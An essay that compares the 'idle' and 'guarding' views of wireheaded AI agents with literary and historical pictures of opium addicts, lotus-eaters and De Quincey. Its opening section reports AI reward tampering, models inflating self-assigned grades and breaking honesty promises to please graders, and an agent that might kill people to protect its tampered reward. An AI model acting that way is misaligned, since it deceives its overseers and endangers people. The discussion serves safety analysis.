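# The idle addict: opium dens, lotus-eaters and the intuition that a wireheaded agent would do nothing

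## What wireheading is and why addicts come into it

Wireheading is getting reward by acting directly on the reward signal, or on the brain's reward system, instead of doing what the reward is meant to encourage. A person, animal or machine that does this is called a wirehead, a word from science fiction about electrodes in the brain. For a machine, wireheading roughly means raising its own score without doing the work the score is meant to measure.

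Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about what such a machine would do afterwards. Some expect it to stop, since it already has all the reward it can get. Others expect it to keep acting, perhaps dangerously, to prevent anyone from taking the reward away. Addicts come into it because a machine that stops resembles the familiar figure of the opium smoker, lying on a couch with no interest in anything else. This resemblance may be why it feels natural to expect the machine to stop, or it may be a coincidence.

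### The reward signal and how a machine can tamper with it

Most of the discussion concerns reinforcement learning, a way of training machines by trial and error. The learning machine, called an agent, takes an action and gets back a number, called the reward signal. The agent learns which actions tend to bring higher numbers and shifts towards them. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* compares this to a dog learning which actions lead to a treat. The number is useful to the designer only as a stand-in for something they want, such as a won game or a clean floor.

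The agent aims to maximize its total reward over time, and designers usually make later rewards count for somewhat less than earlier ones. They use a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, so that a reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps away γ² times as much, and so on. If the reward at each step is at most 1, the total is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Even with each step's reward capped, the total still depends on how long the rewards continue.

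AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety, explains wireheading by imagining a counter in the agent's head that tracks how satisfied it is. The agent is wireheaded if something turns the counter up directly. The tampering can also happen at the sensors. In the Oxford article's example, an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a human smile glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens.

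Wireheading is narrower than reward hacking, the general name for exploiting a badly chosen reward. A game-playing program that exploits a bug to score thousands of points is reward hacking, but the scoreboard still works as designed. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) reserve "wireheading" for cases where the agent interferes with the measurement itself. They also give a short proof that such interference can be the best policy. Suppose that tampering always gives the full reward of 1, that honest work gives at most some smaller amount r, and that the agent can always tamper. Then each step of honest work loses the agent at least 1 − r in reward and can't improve its future reward, because it could already get the maximum at every later step by tampering.

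Their experiment used two small language models that graded their own answers and received the grade as reward. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, soon received a reward of about 0.95 for summarising news articles, while the measured quality of its summaries was near 0.05. When the same model was trained on outside grades, the quality reached about 0.20. The other model, Mistral-7B, also inflated its grades at arithmetic but kept getting about three-quarters of the sums right, so a machine can evidently tamper with its reward and still do its task.

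A proof about which policy earns the most reward doesn't show whether training produces an agent that cares about reward at all. AISafety.info notes that proponents of shard theory, who hold that training leaves an agent with a collection of learned drives, think wireheading unlikely. Recent evidence points the other way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training and used invented documents to teach them different beliefs about what the grader rewarded. A late snapshot broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when taught that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when taught that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. This is not yet wireheading, because the models sought the grader's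 approval without seizing control of the grade, but it makes the question of what a wirehead would do less remote.

### The idle view and the guarding view

The idle view is that a wireheaded agent would stop acting on the world and so be harmless. *Artificial intelligence wireheading*, an online post by a self-described occasional reader of AI safety research, presents this view in nearly its simplest form. Stories of AI takeover often feature an agent that turns the world into paperclips because each paperclip adds to its reward. The post questions why a superintelligent agent would go to that trouble when it could increase the reward number directly. On this reasoning, an advanced AI would usually "brick" itself, meaning that it would stop responding to commands and lose interest in everything except its reward.

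The argument is that a wireheaded agent would do nothing more because it acts only to increase its reward, which is already at the maximum.

The guarding view is that a wireheaded agent would keep acting to protect its reward from interruption. In the Oxford article, the agent with the photograph over its lens might eliminate any human who could remove the photograph. In The Conversation, the same researchers describe an agent that would want to use all available energy to secure a fortress around its camera.

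Both camps can agree that the agent is getting the maximum reward for the current step, but they disagree about the total. Suppose each step carries a chance p that somebody switches the tampered reward off for good. With a full reward of 1 per step and a discount factor γ, the expected total is then 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). If γ = 0.99 and p is 1%, the total is about 50, half of what the agent would collect if there were no risk. Reducing p to 0.1% raises the total to about 91. The agent therefore still has a great deal to do, and would give up as many as forty steps of full reward to reduce the risk that much.

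The same calculation can also favour idleness. With γ = 0.5, the agent gives little weight to rewards more than a step or two away, and the same reduction in risk is worth less than a fiftieth of one step's reward. If p is zero, or if nothing the agent does can change p, guarding gains it nothing at any value of γ. Africa and Ting's proof assumes this kind of security, since the tampering action is always available in their set-up. The disagreement therefore depends on how far ahead the agent looks, whether anyone could interrupt it, and whether it could make interruption less likely, rather than on pleasure, drowsiness or drugs.

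Neither view describes well how small agents have so far behaved when given a real opportunity to tamper. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents in a simple grid world to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents were rewarded for reaching the goal and whenever something relieved one of three artificial "needs" that grew over time. Some agents also had an extra action that reset all the needs to zero. Those agents learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without the extra action. Their needs stayed close to zero, so by that measure they were satisfied, but they kept acting. They chose among their seven actions almost at random, wandered until time ran out or nearly so, and usually picked up the key but seldom opened the door. They used the reset on between 6% and 27% of steps, where chance would give 14%.

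This was a failure of learning. Metoyer calculated that the best course was to press the reset once or twice and then solve the task, because reaching the goal still gave extra reward. The agents also had no need to guard the reset, since nothing in the grid threatened to take it away.

### The inert addict

The inert addict is the image of a drug user who is motionless, contented and indifferent to everything else. The image has four parts. First, the addict is visibly content, because the drug supplies all the happiness there is to want. Second, the addict is still, usually lying down, in the drowsy state that nineteenth-century writers called torpor. Third, the addict has forgotten all duties and no longer cares about family, work or the journey home. Fourth, the addict makes no visible effort to get the drug, which is already in the pipe or on the table. The image leaves out who paid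 for the drug and what will happen when it is gone.

Each part has a counterpart in the idle view. Contentment corresponds to maximum reward, stillness to taking no further action, and the forgotten duties to the task the designers set. The missing effort corresponds to a supply of the drug or reward that keeps arriving without any work by the user. The comparison depends heavily on this free supply, because an addict who has to find money and a dealer by tomorrow morning is a poor model for a machine with nothing left to do, though a rather good one for a machine that guards its supply.

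People who reject the idle view can also use the comparison with addicts. The Oxford article likens its camera-covering agent to a heroin addict, but argues that the agent would go on choosing its actions very effectively, because heroin impairs the addict's mind and a high reward need not impair the machine's.

Tolerance and withdrawal make it hard for someone addicted to opium or a similar drug to keep up an inert way of life. Tolerance is the weakening of a drug's effect with repeated use. The dose that once brought drowsiness comes to do much less, and the user needs a larger one to feel the same. Withdrawal is the illness that follows when a dependent user stops or sharply cuts down. With opiates it typically brings restlessness, aching, sweating, sickness and poor sleep. Another dose relieves these symptoms, so the user has a strong reason to get up and look for more.

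Being under the drug is different from living as a user. The effects last some hours after a dose, and if the dose is large enough the person may well lie still and want nothing. A user's life also includes the rest of the day, with whatever the person does to earn money, obtain the next dose and keep a household going. A witness who meets users only while they are smoking can describe those hours truthfully and still give a misleading account of how users live.

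A machine's reward signal produces no tolerance or withdrawal unless its designers build in something similar. Metoyer's agents had a weak version of this because their needs gradually returned after every reset. When the needs grew four times as fast, the agents pressed the reset two to four times as often.

### Three separate claims

The idea that a popular but false picture of addicts misled people about machines combines three claims: the picture was popular, it was false, and it influenced how people thought about machines. Any of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

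One claim is that the image was widespread. Evidence for it would be inert addicts appearing often in poems, newspapers, novels and official testimony, and being presented there as typical. If readers were just as used to addicts who steal and scheme, that would count against the claim, because most people would not have pictured a motionless body when they thought of an addict.

The image may also misdescribe how users behave. Checking this means comparing it with observers' records of how much real users took, whether they worked, how they paid, and what they did between doses. The answer may differ between light and heavy smokers, or between the hour after a dose and the next morning. The image may be accurate for only a few users.

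The remaining claim is that the image of the inert addict is the reason, or a large part of the reason, people expect a wireheaded machine to do nothing. The image could be both common and false without having influenced that expectation, because there is a separate argument that such a machine would be idle. Three kinds of evidence bear on the claim.

The most direct evidence would be people who hold the idle view openly comparing the machine to an addict. If they do so regularly, the image is at least present in their thinking. *Artificial intelligence wireheading* is a mixed case, since it compares the machine to a person with stimulated pleasure circuits but does not mention drugs. This evidence is weak in both directions, because a writer may reach the conclusion by argument and add the addict later as an illustration, and the image can also shape what seems obvious to someone who never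 mentions it.

One can also check whether the conclusion holds without the comparison to addiction. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* shows how such an argument might go, using hunger instead. It considers an AI that cares mainly about its score. Developers would give this AI close to the top score on every task, plus a small bonus for good work, as long as they did not catch it undermining their control. The AI would then have little to gain from a takeover, much as a person with enough to eat has little reason to steal bread. The author adds that the arrangement could fail if the AI doubted the developers' promise or felt sure that a takeover would succeed.

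This argument keeps the idle view's claim that a satisfied AI would be less dangerous but drops the claim that it would do nothing, since the AI is supposed to carry on working. The argument doesn't rely on the comparison with addicts, so the conclusion has other support, but that comparison may still be why people first found the conclusion plausible.

Experiments on people's intuitions could get closer to that. Researchers might describe the same self-rewarding machine to three groups, comparing it to an opium smoker for one, to a well-fed animal for another and to nothing for the third, and then ask each group what the machine will do next. They might also tell some participants beforehand how opiate users spend an ordinary day. If people who had just learned that addicts are busy were less inclined to expect idleness, the image of the addict would be partly responsible for the intuition.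 If learning this made no difference, the intuition would more likely come from something else, perhaps the thought that an agent with nothing to gain has no reason to move.

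## The lotus-eaters in Homer and Tennyson

The lotus-eaters are the oldest idle drug-takers in this history. Homer gives their story twenty-three lines in Book 9 of the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus tells a foreign king about his voyage home from Troy. Alfred Tennyson's 1832 retelling is several times as long, and the drowsy, reclining lotus-eater comes mostly from it.

### What Homer's sailors want

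After nine days of bad winds, Odysseus's ships reach the country of the Lotus-eaters, who live on food from flowers. The crews take on water and eat beside the ships. Odysseus then sends two men and a herald to find out who lives there. The Lotus-eaters mean them no harm and give them some lotus to taste.

In four lines, Homer says that anyone who ate the honey-sweet fruit no longer wanted to bring back a report or go home. He wanted to stay among the Lotus-eaters, feeding on lotus, and to forget the journey home. In the Greek text in Dickinson College Commentaries' *The Lotus Eaters. The Cyclopes*, "to stay" and "to forget" both depend on the verb *boulonto*, "they wished", so the men want to forget. The English version on Perseids describes them as "forgetful of their homeward way", which sounds more like simple memory loss.

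Odysseus brings the men back by force. They weep as he drags them under the rowing benches and ties them there. He hurries everyone else aboard in case they eat the lotus too, and the crew row away.

Nobody in the passage sleeps, lies down or grows drowsy. The men have lost one aim and acquired another, and they care enough about the new one to cry when Odysseus stops them from pursuing it. Homer doesn't say that they fought, but Odysseus tied them up, presumably because he expected them to go back if he left them loose. Homer clearly supplies two of the four parts of the inert addict, the forgotten duties and the drug that requires no effort. He says little about contentment, beyond the sweetness of the fruit, and nothing about stillness.

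The essay in Dickinson College Commentaries argues that the danger in the episode is oblivion. Sailors who forget home will be forgotten there, and a hero who lives by his reputation in a sense ceases to exist when he is forgotten. If this is right, Homer didn't need to describe how lotus-eaters spend their days, because what mattered to the story was that the lotus would keep the sailors from going home.

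Homer also doesn't say how the lotus grows or who picks it, only that the hosts hand it over. In the lines that follow, though, he describes the land of the one-eyed Cyclopes, where wheat, barley and vines grow without anyone ploughing or sowing. Even with crops that need no work, Polyphemus, the Cyclops whom Odysseus meets there, stays busy as a careful shepherd who keeps his cave tidy and makes cheese.

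### Tennyson's weary mariners

Tennyson published his poem in December 1832 and revised it heavily for a collection of 1842. Five stanzas describe the landing, and then the sailors sing a long "Choric Song" about why they will stay. Odysseus, whom Tennyson calls only "he", speaks the first two lines and does not speak again. As The Victorian Web points out, he never rescues the men, so the poem leaves out the weeping and the ropes of Homer's version.

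The men in Tennyson's *The Lotos-eaters* are tired before they taste the lotos. The poem opens with their captain shouting "Courage!", which suggests that their spirits are already low. They complain of weariness only after eating, so the lotos may affect the complaint, but the causes they give predate the meal. In the 1832 version they blame the "weariness and wild alarm" of the sea, and in the 1842 version they add years of war and eyes worn out by steering by the stars.

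In Tennyson's poem, the lotos makes the surf sound far away and a friend's voice sound thin. A man who has eaten it seems "deep-asleep" yet is "all awake". The mariners sit down on the sand and enjoy dreaming of their country, wives and children, but they cannot face more rowing. Homer's sailors wanted to forget the journey home, whereas Tennyson's remember home fondly and decide against the journey.

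They also argue that human beings, the highest of creatures, should not be the only ones to toil when everything else in nature rests. A leaf unfolds, an apple ripens and a flower fades without effort. Labour, they say, gains them nothing that lasts, because life ends in death and whatever people achieve soon belongs to the past. In a stanza added in 1842, they think about Ithaca, their home island. Their sons have inherited, they would look like strangers, and princes may have taken over the house. Even if they got back, they would have to work to restore order.

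A sober sailor could use any of these arguments. The last is rather shrewd, since in the *Odyssey* a crowd of suitors has moved into Odysseus's house. Catherine Barnes Stevenson's *The Shade of Homer Exorcises the Ghost of De Quincey* (1982) cites Christopher Ricks, who thought the men were rationalising, and Jerome Buckley, who heard badly hidden guilt. Either would explain why they argue for so long and why, in the 1842 ending, they propose to swear an oath to stay, which they would not need if they had lost all interest in leaving.

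Tennyson's mariners also stop for a different reason than the one behind the idle view. They stop because rowing and fighting have become painful, not because they have nothing left to gain. A machine need not feel anything like that pain, so anyone who pictures a wirehead as one of these sailors may be assuming, without noticing, that it is exhausted too.

### How the verse produces torpor

Tennyson's mariners talk at length despite their stupor. Much of the impression of torpor comes from the sound of the lines, and it begins before anyone has eaten the lotus.

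Tennyson's opening stanza rhymes "land" with "land". English poets usually avoid rhyming a word with itself, because readers expect a new word. Literary Theory and Criticism, a website of introductory essays, reports that Tennyson called the repetition "lazier" than an ordinary rhyme. The fourth line then repeats "afternoon" from the third to describe a land where it always seems to be afternoon.

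The stanza form, which Tennyson took from the sixteenth-century poet Edmund Spenser, adds to this. It has nine lines but only three rhyme sounds, in the pattern ababbcbcc, so the same sounds keep recurring. In the first stanza the rhymes are on "land", on "soon", "swoon" and "moon", and on "dream", "stream" and "seem". Interesting Literature's *A Short Analysis of Tennyson's 'The Lotos-Eaters'* (2018) notes that the meanings of the last three words run into one another, as their sounds do. The ninth line has twelve syllables where the others have ten, and Tennyson uses the extra length to describe a waterfall that seems "to fall and pause and fall".

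Tennyson stretches the lines further in the first part of the sailors' song. Four consecutive lines end in "deep", "creep", "weep" and "sleep", and they grow from six syllables to eight, ten and twelve, so each rhyme takes longer to arrive than the one before.

Tennyson's revisions to *The Lotus-Eaters* mostly made the scene quieter. In the 1832 text, the moon "burned" above the valley and the mountains were "thundercloven thrones". By 1842, the moon "stood" there and the mountains were "silent pinnacles". Tennyson also cut the bleating ewes and leaping lizard that ended the first version. A reader can remember motionless bodies when much of the stillness is in the scenery and the metre.

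### Was the lotos opium?

Many readers have taken the lotos for opium. Colman (2016), in *Addictive Reading*, calls it an obvious stand-in for an opiate and credits Stevenson with much of the evidence that Tennyson had in mind opium, and specifically Thomas De Quincey's *Confessions of an English Opium-Eater* of 1821. Tennyson thought De Quincey's prose "as fine as any verse". The sailors' song also mentions a poppy that hangs "in sleep" from a ledge.

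Tennyson also had opium around him in ordinary life. He grew up in Lincolnshire and went to school in Louth. Stevenson cites the historian Terry Parssinen, who found that Louth and nearby market towns sold so much opium that Victorian observers called the area "the opium district". According to the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum's *Alfred Tennyson*, his brother Charles was addicted to opium for many years, and his father was often drunk. The critic Isobel Armstrong, whom Colman quotes, compares the mariners to industrial workers, who often took opium for the same reason the mariners take the lotos, to escape the horrors of labour.

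This makes it likely that Tennyson knew what opium did to people, but it doesn't establish that he was writing about addiction. Walker (2008), in *Coming like ghosts to trouble joy*, discusses the poem alongside De Quincey but wonders whether it can be read as a poem of addiction. The poppy is weak evidence, because poets had long used it as an emblem of sleep, and John Keats, a strong influence on Tennyson, had written of a figure drowsy with poppy fumes. Rumours that Tennyson took drugs are also weak evidence. He tried to quash them, and Platizky (2002), in *Like Dull Narcotics, Numbing Pain*, contrasts such speculation with his aversion to opium.

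The mariners also lack most of what marks an addict. They have only just tasted the lotos, and none of them needs a larger dose, falls ill without it, or tries and fails to give it up. They look forward to eating it daily, but their song is far more about rest than about the fruit. The Victorian Web therefore reads the poem as a criticism of British work habits and imperial duty, with the island as an escape from the toil of industrial Britain. Another possible source is Spenser's Despair, who tempts a tired knight, without any drug, with the thought of rest after a stormy voyage.

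Reading the lotos-eaters as opium addicts doesn't have to make them inert either. Colman accepts that they are sluggish and trapped, but still classes them as "insatiable seekers", whose habit keeps them looking for further experience.

Reading opium into Homer is even harder. De Quincey believed that Homer knew the drug, but the substance usually identified as opium is nepenthe, a remedy for grief that Helen serves in Book 4 of the *Odyssey*, not the lotus. Scholars have identified the lotus with various plants, including the jujube, a shrub whose berries people ate in North Africa. The comparison between opium and the lotus still caught on, and an 1866 article called the smokers in a London opium den lotus-eaters.

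### A supply that never fails

Tennyson's mariners can rest because nobody has to work for the lotos. The islanders carry branches of it down to the ship. It grows beside every creek, and its yellow dust blows across the hills. The sailors see no need to store it, pay for it or defend it.

In the 1832 version of Tennyson's poem, the mariners promise to stay in the golden valley "till the Lotos fail", so their rest depends on the plant. Tennyson dropped the phrase in 1842. In the new ending, the men want to live like gods, who lie beside their nectar while the people below plough, sow and store a little wheat, wine and oil each year. People store food because a harvest can fail. The gods don't have that worry, and the mariners now talk as if they don't either. Neither version shows what they would do if the lotos stopped growing.

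Homer does show the supply being cut off, though by Odysseus rather than by a bad season. The sailors take no precautions against him, which is not what the guarding view predicts. Once he has seized them, nothing they do can get the lotus back, and they can only weep.

In a medieval legend, the same loss has a different outcome because there is a condition for return. The legend is about the Nizari Ismailis, a Shia Muslim community that held mountain fortresses in Persia and Syria until the Mongols overran their state in 1256. European storytellers called them the Assassins and their leader the Old Man of the Mountain. In the National Institute of Informatics' *Marco Polo*, the Old Man gives young men opium to drink. They sleep for three days and nights and wake in a garden with palaces, wine and attentive women, convinced they are in paradise.

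The friar Odoric of Pordenone, who died in 1331, tells what happens next in the National Institute of Informatics' *Cathay and the Way Thither*. When the Old Man wants somebody dead, he picks the youth who most enjoys the garden, drugs him and has him carried out asleep. The youth wakes in "a madness of grief" and begs to return. The Old Man tells him that he must first kill a certain king or baron, and promises to bring him back to paradise afterwards, alive or dead, and the youth does the killing.

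Daftary (1994), in *Introduction to The Assassin Legends*, concludes that Europeans invented the tales of hashish and the secret garden, so the tales are not a record of how drug users behaved. Europeans developed them in stages during the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, drawing on local gossip and the hostility of other Muslims. No similar story has turned up in medieval Islamic sources, even though the Muslims who wrote them disliked the Nizaris. Daftary thinks the drug appealed to Europeans because it seemed to explain why men would risk their lives on their leader's orders. According to the Institute of Ismaili Studies, enemies of the Nizaris used *hashishi* as a term of abuse, and the Crusaders' stories most likely grew out of the word.

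The accounts differ on the drug. The assassins' name suggests hashish, which comes from cannabis, but the translation of Polo has opium and Odoric mentions only "a certain potion". The poet Robert Southey, as Stevenson notes, confused the two drugs and so named opium as the one that carried the assassins to paradise. In Polo's and Odoric's versions, the drug only puts the youths to sleep while someone moves them. The pleasure comes from the garden, and they are awake and sober when they set out to kill.

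While he is inside, Odoric's youth lives much as Tennyson's mariners hope to, with every pleasure provided and nothing to do. He becomes dangerous because somebody else controls the gate and will let him back in if he commits a murder. Europeans widely believed such stories by the fourteenth century, so the idea of a man who would kill to get back to his pleasures was familiar some five hundred years before Tennyson's poem.

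## De Quincey, Coleridge and the Turkish opium-eaters

De Quincey, a scholar who had first taken opium seventeen years earlier, set out in *Confessions of an English Opium-Eater* (1821) to correct several popular beliefs about the drug. One was that opium makes people torpid, a belief he connected with "the numerous pictures of Turkish opium-eaters". British readers evidently had some version of the inert addict in mind more than a decade before Tennyson published "The Lotos-Eaters".

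Those pictures came from travellers and novelists. Two of the more detailed travellers' accounts, however, show opium-eaters waving their arms and chopping wood.

### The opium market in Constantinople

Baron François de Tott, a French officer, spent years in Turkey and advised the sultan on artillery. *Memoirs of Baron de Tott*, which had reached a second English edition by 1786, describes a row of small shops beside the Süleymaniye mosque in a place known as the market of the opium-eaters. The customers arrive towards evening, pale and sad, with crooked spines and heads twisted to one side. They sit on little sofas under a vine trellis, and each shopkeeper hands out doses to suit his customers' habits. The most hardened swallow up to four pills, each bigger than an olive, with a large glass of cold water, and then they all wait.

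Tott writes, in French, that within an hour the drug "animates these automata", and they gesticulate in a hundred odd and cheerful ways. Each man then goes home talking nonsense, deaf to the jeers of passers-by and convinced that he owns whatever he likes. Tott remarks that people often get much less from reality.

The customers are contented, but they cross the city to buy opium and sit still only before it takes effect. Tott also describes a quieter scene at private concerts, where the guests listen in deep silence with their pipes and a few opium pills. These guests are closer to the inert addict, but people usually sit still at concerts even without opium.

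Tott found the market comical but did not describe how its customers spent their mornings. Smyth, a fellow of the Royal Society who had lived in Turkey, had looked into that question almost a century earlier in *Of the Use of Opium among the Turks* (1695). He asked for the most famous opium-eater in the country around Smyrna, now Izmir, and people sent him to Mustapha Shatoor, a coffee-seller of forty-five who ate three drams of crude opium a day. Smyth invited him to the house, weighed out the drug and watched him eat a dram and a half at nine in the morning. Mustapha apologised for having already taken half a dram, without which he lacked the strength to get out of bed.

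His eyes sparkled and he said he felt refreshed. He went back to his coffee-house, where Smyth found him half an hour later "Labouring heartily" at splitting firewood. At three in the afternoon he returned, ate the same amount again and showed the same signs. He told Smyth that opium never made him drowsy and that too much kept him awake.

Twenty-five years of this had left him with thin, weak legs and gums worn away to the roots of his teeth, and he looked twenty years older than he was. He spent three small coins a day on opium, as much as on coffee and tobacco together, and only two on bread. Smyth adds that Turkish couriers carried opium to keep themselves going on long journeys. One whose supply had run out collapsed as he entered a merchant's house and recovered when a servant pushed some opium into his mouth.

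Mustapha may have been unusually robust, since Smyth chose him for his fame, and Smyth watched him for only one day. But Smyth directly observed a heavy daily user working after a measured dose, while the courier who lay motionless on the floor had no opium.

De Quincey had a more recent target in Thomas Hope's novel *Anastasius*, whose hero is a Greek adventurer living by errands, tricks and blackmail in Constantinople. The novel appeared anonymously in 1819 and, according to The Victorian Web, caused such a stir that people attributed it to Lord Byron. In a footnote, De Quincey accuses Hope of adopting all the usual errors about opium. He mocks a scene in which an old man with a "snow-white beard", who eats large doses himself, warns Anastasius that the drug kills people early or drives them mad. The old man is poor evidence for this, since he has reached old age and gives what the other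 characters take for wise advice. De Quincey jokingly suggests that he wanted Anastasius's golden box of opium for himself and hoped to frighten him into giving it up.

### Opium evenings in London

De Quincey's first argument against the claim that opium causes torpor is about timing. He says opium stimulates the user first, and that in his early years this stage lasted more than eight hours. Sleepiness comes afterwards, so a sensible user takes the dose early enough for it to arrive at bedtime. If Turkish opium-eaters sit on logs of wood "like so many equestrian statues", he blames their stupidity.

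As evidence, De Quincey describes his own evenings between 1804 and 1812. About once in three weeks, usually on a Tuesday or a Saturday, he drank laudanum and went out. He often paid five shillings for a gallery seat at the opera to hear the Italian singer Giuseppina Grassini. He thought opium made him a better listener because it made the mind more active, and the mind has to construct musical pleasure from the sounds that reach the ear.

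On other Saturdays De Quincey wandered to the markets where poor families spent their wages. He listened to husbands and wives discussing what they could afford, and sometimes joined in with advice. He was glad to hear that bread was cheaper or that onions soon would be. Some of these walks took him so far that he got lost in the alleys while trying to steer home by the pole star.

This is good evidence that opium doesn't make everybody lie down, but much weaker evidence about addicts, because De Quincey was not yet addicted. He took it once every three weeks, or about seventeen evenings a year, and deliberately spaced those evenings out because the pleasure depended on long gaps. He was comparing them with the settled habits of men who needed the drug every day. He also concedes that opium may produce some torpor "in the end". Mustapha Shatoor's case would be better evidence that opium doesn't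 necessarily make addicts idle.

So would some of the English users whom De Quincey mentions in passing. Cotton manufacturers in Manchester told him that opium-eating was spreading quickly among their workers, whose wages were too low for beer or spirits. On Saturday afternoons the druggists covered their counters with pills of one, two or three grains for the evening's customers. De Quincey tells the story to show how common the habit was. It also suggests that many weekend users were back at the mill on Monday, though he doesn't say so.

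### Motionless from sunset to sunrise

De Quincey describes going to markets and theatres after taking opium, but admits that they are the wrong places for an opium-eater in the "divinest state". In that state, the opium-eater finds crowds oppressive and even music too coarse, and wants solitude and silence. More than once, on a summer night, De Quincey sat at an open window overlooking the sea and a large town, usually taken to be Liverpool. He stayed there from sunset to sunrise, "motionless, and without wishing to move".

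This passage contains nearly the whole image of the inert addict. He is happy and still, and he makes no effort to get the drug because he has already taken it. Only complete forgetting is missing, since the town represented the world and its sorrows, which he had left behind but had not "wholly forgotten".

It is also the closest the book comes to the idle view, since De Quincey stays where he is because he wants nothing else. He expected readers to accuse him of mysticism or passivity. He answered that the calm seemed "no product of inertia" but the result of great forces in balance, and that his thoughts moved tirelessly throughout. Nobody else could check what his mind was doing, and a visitor would have seen only a man sitting in a chair.

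It is hard to blame De Quincey's stillness on opium's later, sleepy stage, because he says the excitement lasted eight hours or more, and a midsummer night near Liverpool lasts only about seven. He could therefore have been stimulated and motionless at once. His temperament probably mattered too. He says that he was naturally inclined to solitude and thought too much, and that as a younger man he had forced himself into company to avoid melancholy. By the time of these nights, he had stopped resisting the inclination.

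De Quincey's stillness lasted until morning. He still took opium only occasionally at this time, and he describes himself in 1812 as busy with Kant and other German philosophers. Someone who saw him only at the window would not have known about these studies.

### The Turk, the Malay and the English philosopher

De Quincey judges stillness differently in Turks and in himself. He calls Turkish opium-eaters as stupid as the logs they sit on, but describes his own motionless hours at a window as meditation on human life. Nationality is part of his argument from the start, since he offers his London evenings as a test of how far opium can stupefy "the faculties of an Englishman". Writing about the opera, he doubts that any Turk ever got half as much pleasure from opium as he did. He then says even this comparison honours "the barbarians" too much, because they are incapable of intellectual pleasures.

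De Quincey had never been to Turkey. Tott, who had heard Turkish chamber music in Constantinople, reports that its melancholy moved Turkish listeners powerfully. Opium pills were part of these concerts, so Turks had been enjoying something very like the evenings of opium and opera that De Quincey thought were beyond them.

De Quincey thought the effects of opium depended on the mind that received it, so that a man who talks of oxen will dream of oxen. With this theory and his contempt for Turks, he could accept the belief that opium made Turks torpid and still exempt himself. His prejudice weakened his case, because it left that belief about Turks unchallenged. He could have attacked the belief in torpor directly by arguing that Turkish opium-eaters were lively too, as Smyth and Tott had both observed.

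His account of meeting an Asian opium-eater doesn't support the stereotype either. Around 1816, a Malay traveller knocked at his cottage in the mountains of northern England and rested on the floor for an hour. As the man was leaving, De Quincey gave him a piece of opium, assuming that anyone from Asia would be familiar with it. The man divided it into three and swallowed it all at once. De Quincey thought this was enough to kill "three dragoons and their horses", but the traveller continued on his way. De Quincey worried for some days, but when he heard no news of a Malay found dead, he concluded that the man was used to opium.

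If the visit happened as he tells it, the man took an enormous dose and carried on with his journey. The Malay then returned in De Quincey's dreams, bringing others who ran "a-muck" at him, attacking in a murderous frenzy. In the *Confessions*, then, the Asian opium-takers De Quincey reads about are as still as statues and those he dreams about are killers, but the one who comes to his door rests and then leaves.

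### Wanting to act and failing

In 1813, a severe stomach complaint led De Quincey to take opium every day. At his peak he took 320 grains a day, or 8,000 drops of laudanum, about eighty small teaspoonfuls by his reckoning. Shortly before 1816 he cut this to forty grains, or 1,000 drops, without much difficulty. His deep melancholy lifted within a day. He could read Kant again, or "fancied" that he could, and he called the following year the happiest of his life.

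If Smyth used the apothecaries' dram of sixty grains, Mustapha Shatoor ate 180 grains a day, more than four times what De Quincey took in his happy year and a little over half of what he took at his worst. The comparison is very rough because opium varied a great deal in strength, as De Quincey warns, so we can't tell from the figures which man was more heavily drugged. But they make it unlikely that a large dose alone was enough to stop a person from working.

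The happy year ended in 1817. The part of the book called "The Pains of Opium" covers the next three and a half years, when De Quincey had terrifying dreams and could hardly work. For nearly two years he read only one book, a treatise on political economy by David Ricardo that a friend sent him in 1819. He was so excited by it that he dictated a short work of his own to his wife. A printer hired an extra typesetter, and his work was advertised twice. But De Quincey couldn't write the preface and the dedication to Ricardo, the only parts left to do, so he cancelled the printing.

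Letters lay on De Quincey's desk for weeks or months before he could write a few words in reply. He says that without M. the household accounts would have fallen into hopeless confusion. Portraits of the idle opium-eater often leave out someone like her who pays the bills.

De Quincey calls this condition "intellectual torpor", although he had earlier denied that opium causes torpor. It has little in common with contented torpor, because the opium-eater, he writes, "loses none of his moral sensibilities or aspirations". He wants to do his duty as much as ever and can see what it requires, but he lacks the power even to attempt it. De Quincey compares him to a man too ill to leave his bed who has to watch somebody attack a person he loves.

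A visitor might have trouble telling De Quincey in his later years from De Quincey at the window, since he sat or lay still in both cases. At the window he had no wish to move, but in the later years he wanted to and couldn't. In his excited state at the opera and the markets, he both wanted to move and could.

Only De Quincey's contented stillness at the window supports the idle view, which expects an agent to stop because it has no reason to go on. In his later paralysis he still wanted to act but couldn't, so it isn't evidence that addicts stop wanting things.

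De Quincey was also active when he tried to give up opium. He found he could easily reduce the dose to a certain point, but every cut after that hurt badly. By 1822 he was usually taking 170 or 180 drops a day. On 24 June he went down to 130, and three days later to 80, where he stayed for about a month. He then dropped to 60, and the next day to nothing. He lasted ninety hours before taking another dose, whose size he does not give.

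During the first six weeks of this experiment, De Quincey slept at most three hours a day and sneezed for up to two hours at a time. In a letter from those weeks, he complains that he cannot "stand still or sit for two minutes together". He says that more thoughts came to him in an hour than in a whole year under opium, but he was too agitated to write most of them down. Interrupting the supply of opium that had kept him quiet made him restless.

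De Quincey says little about struggling to get opium. It was legal, and because his cottage was a long way from the nearest druggist, he kept about a quart of laudanum in a decanter. Getting each day's dose therefore took almost no effort.

### Coleridge and the druggists

Samuel Taylor Coleridge, the poet and critic, had a harder time because he and his friends were trying to keep laudanum away from him. De Quincey knew him well. A footnote in the *Confessions* mentions a celebrated man who, if the reports were true, had taken far more opium than De Quincey, and readers have generally taken him to be Coleridge.

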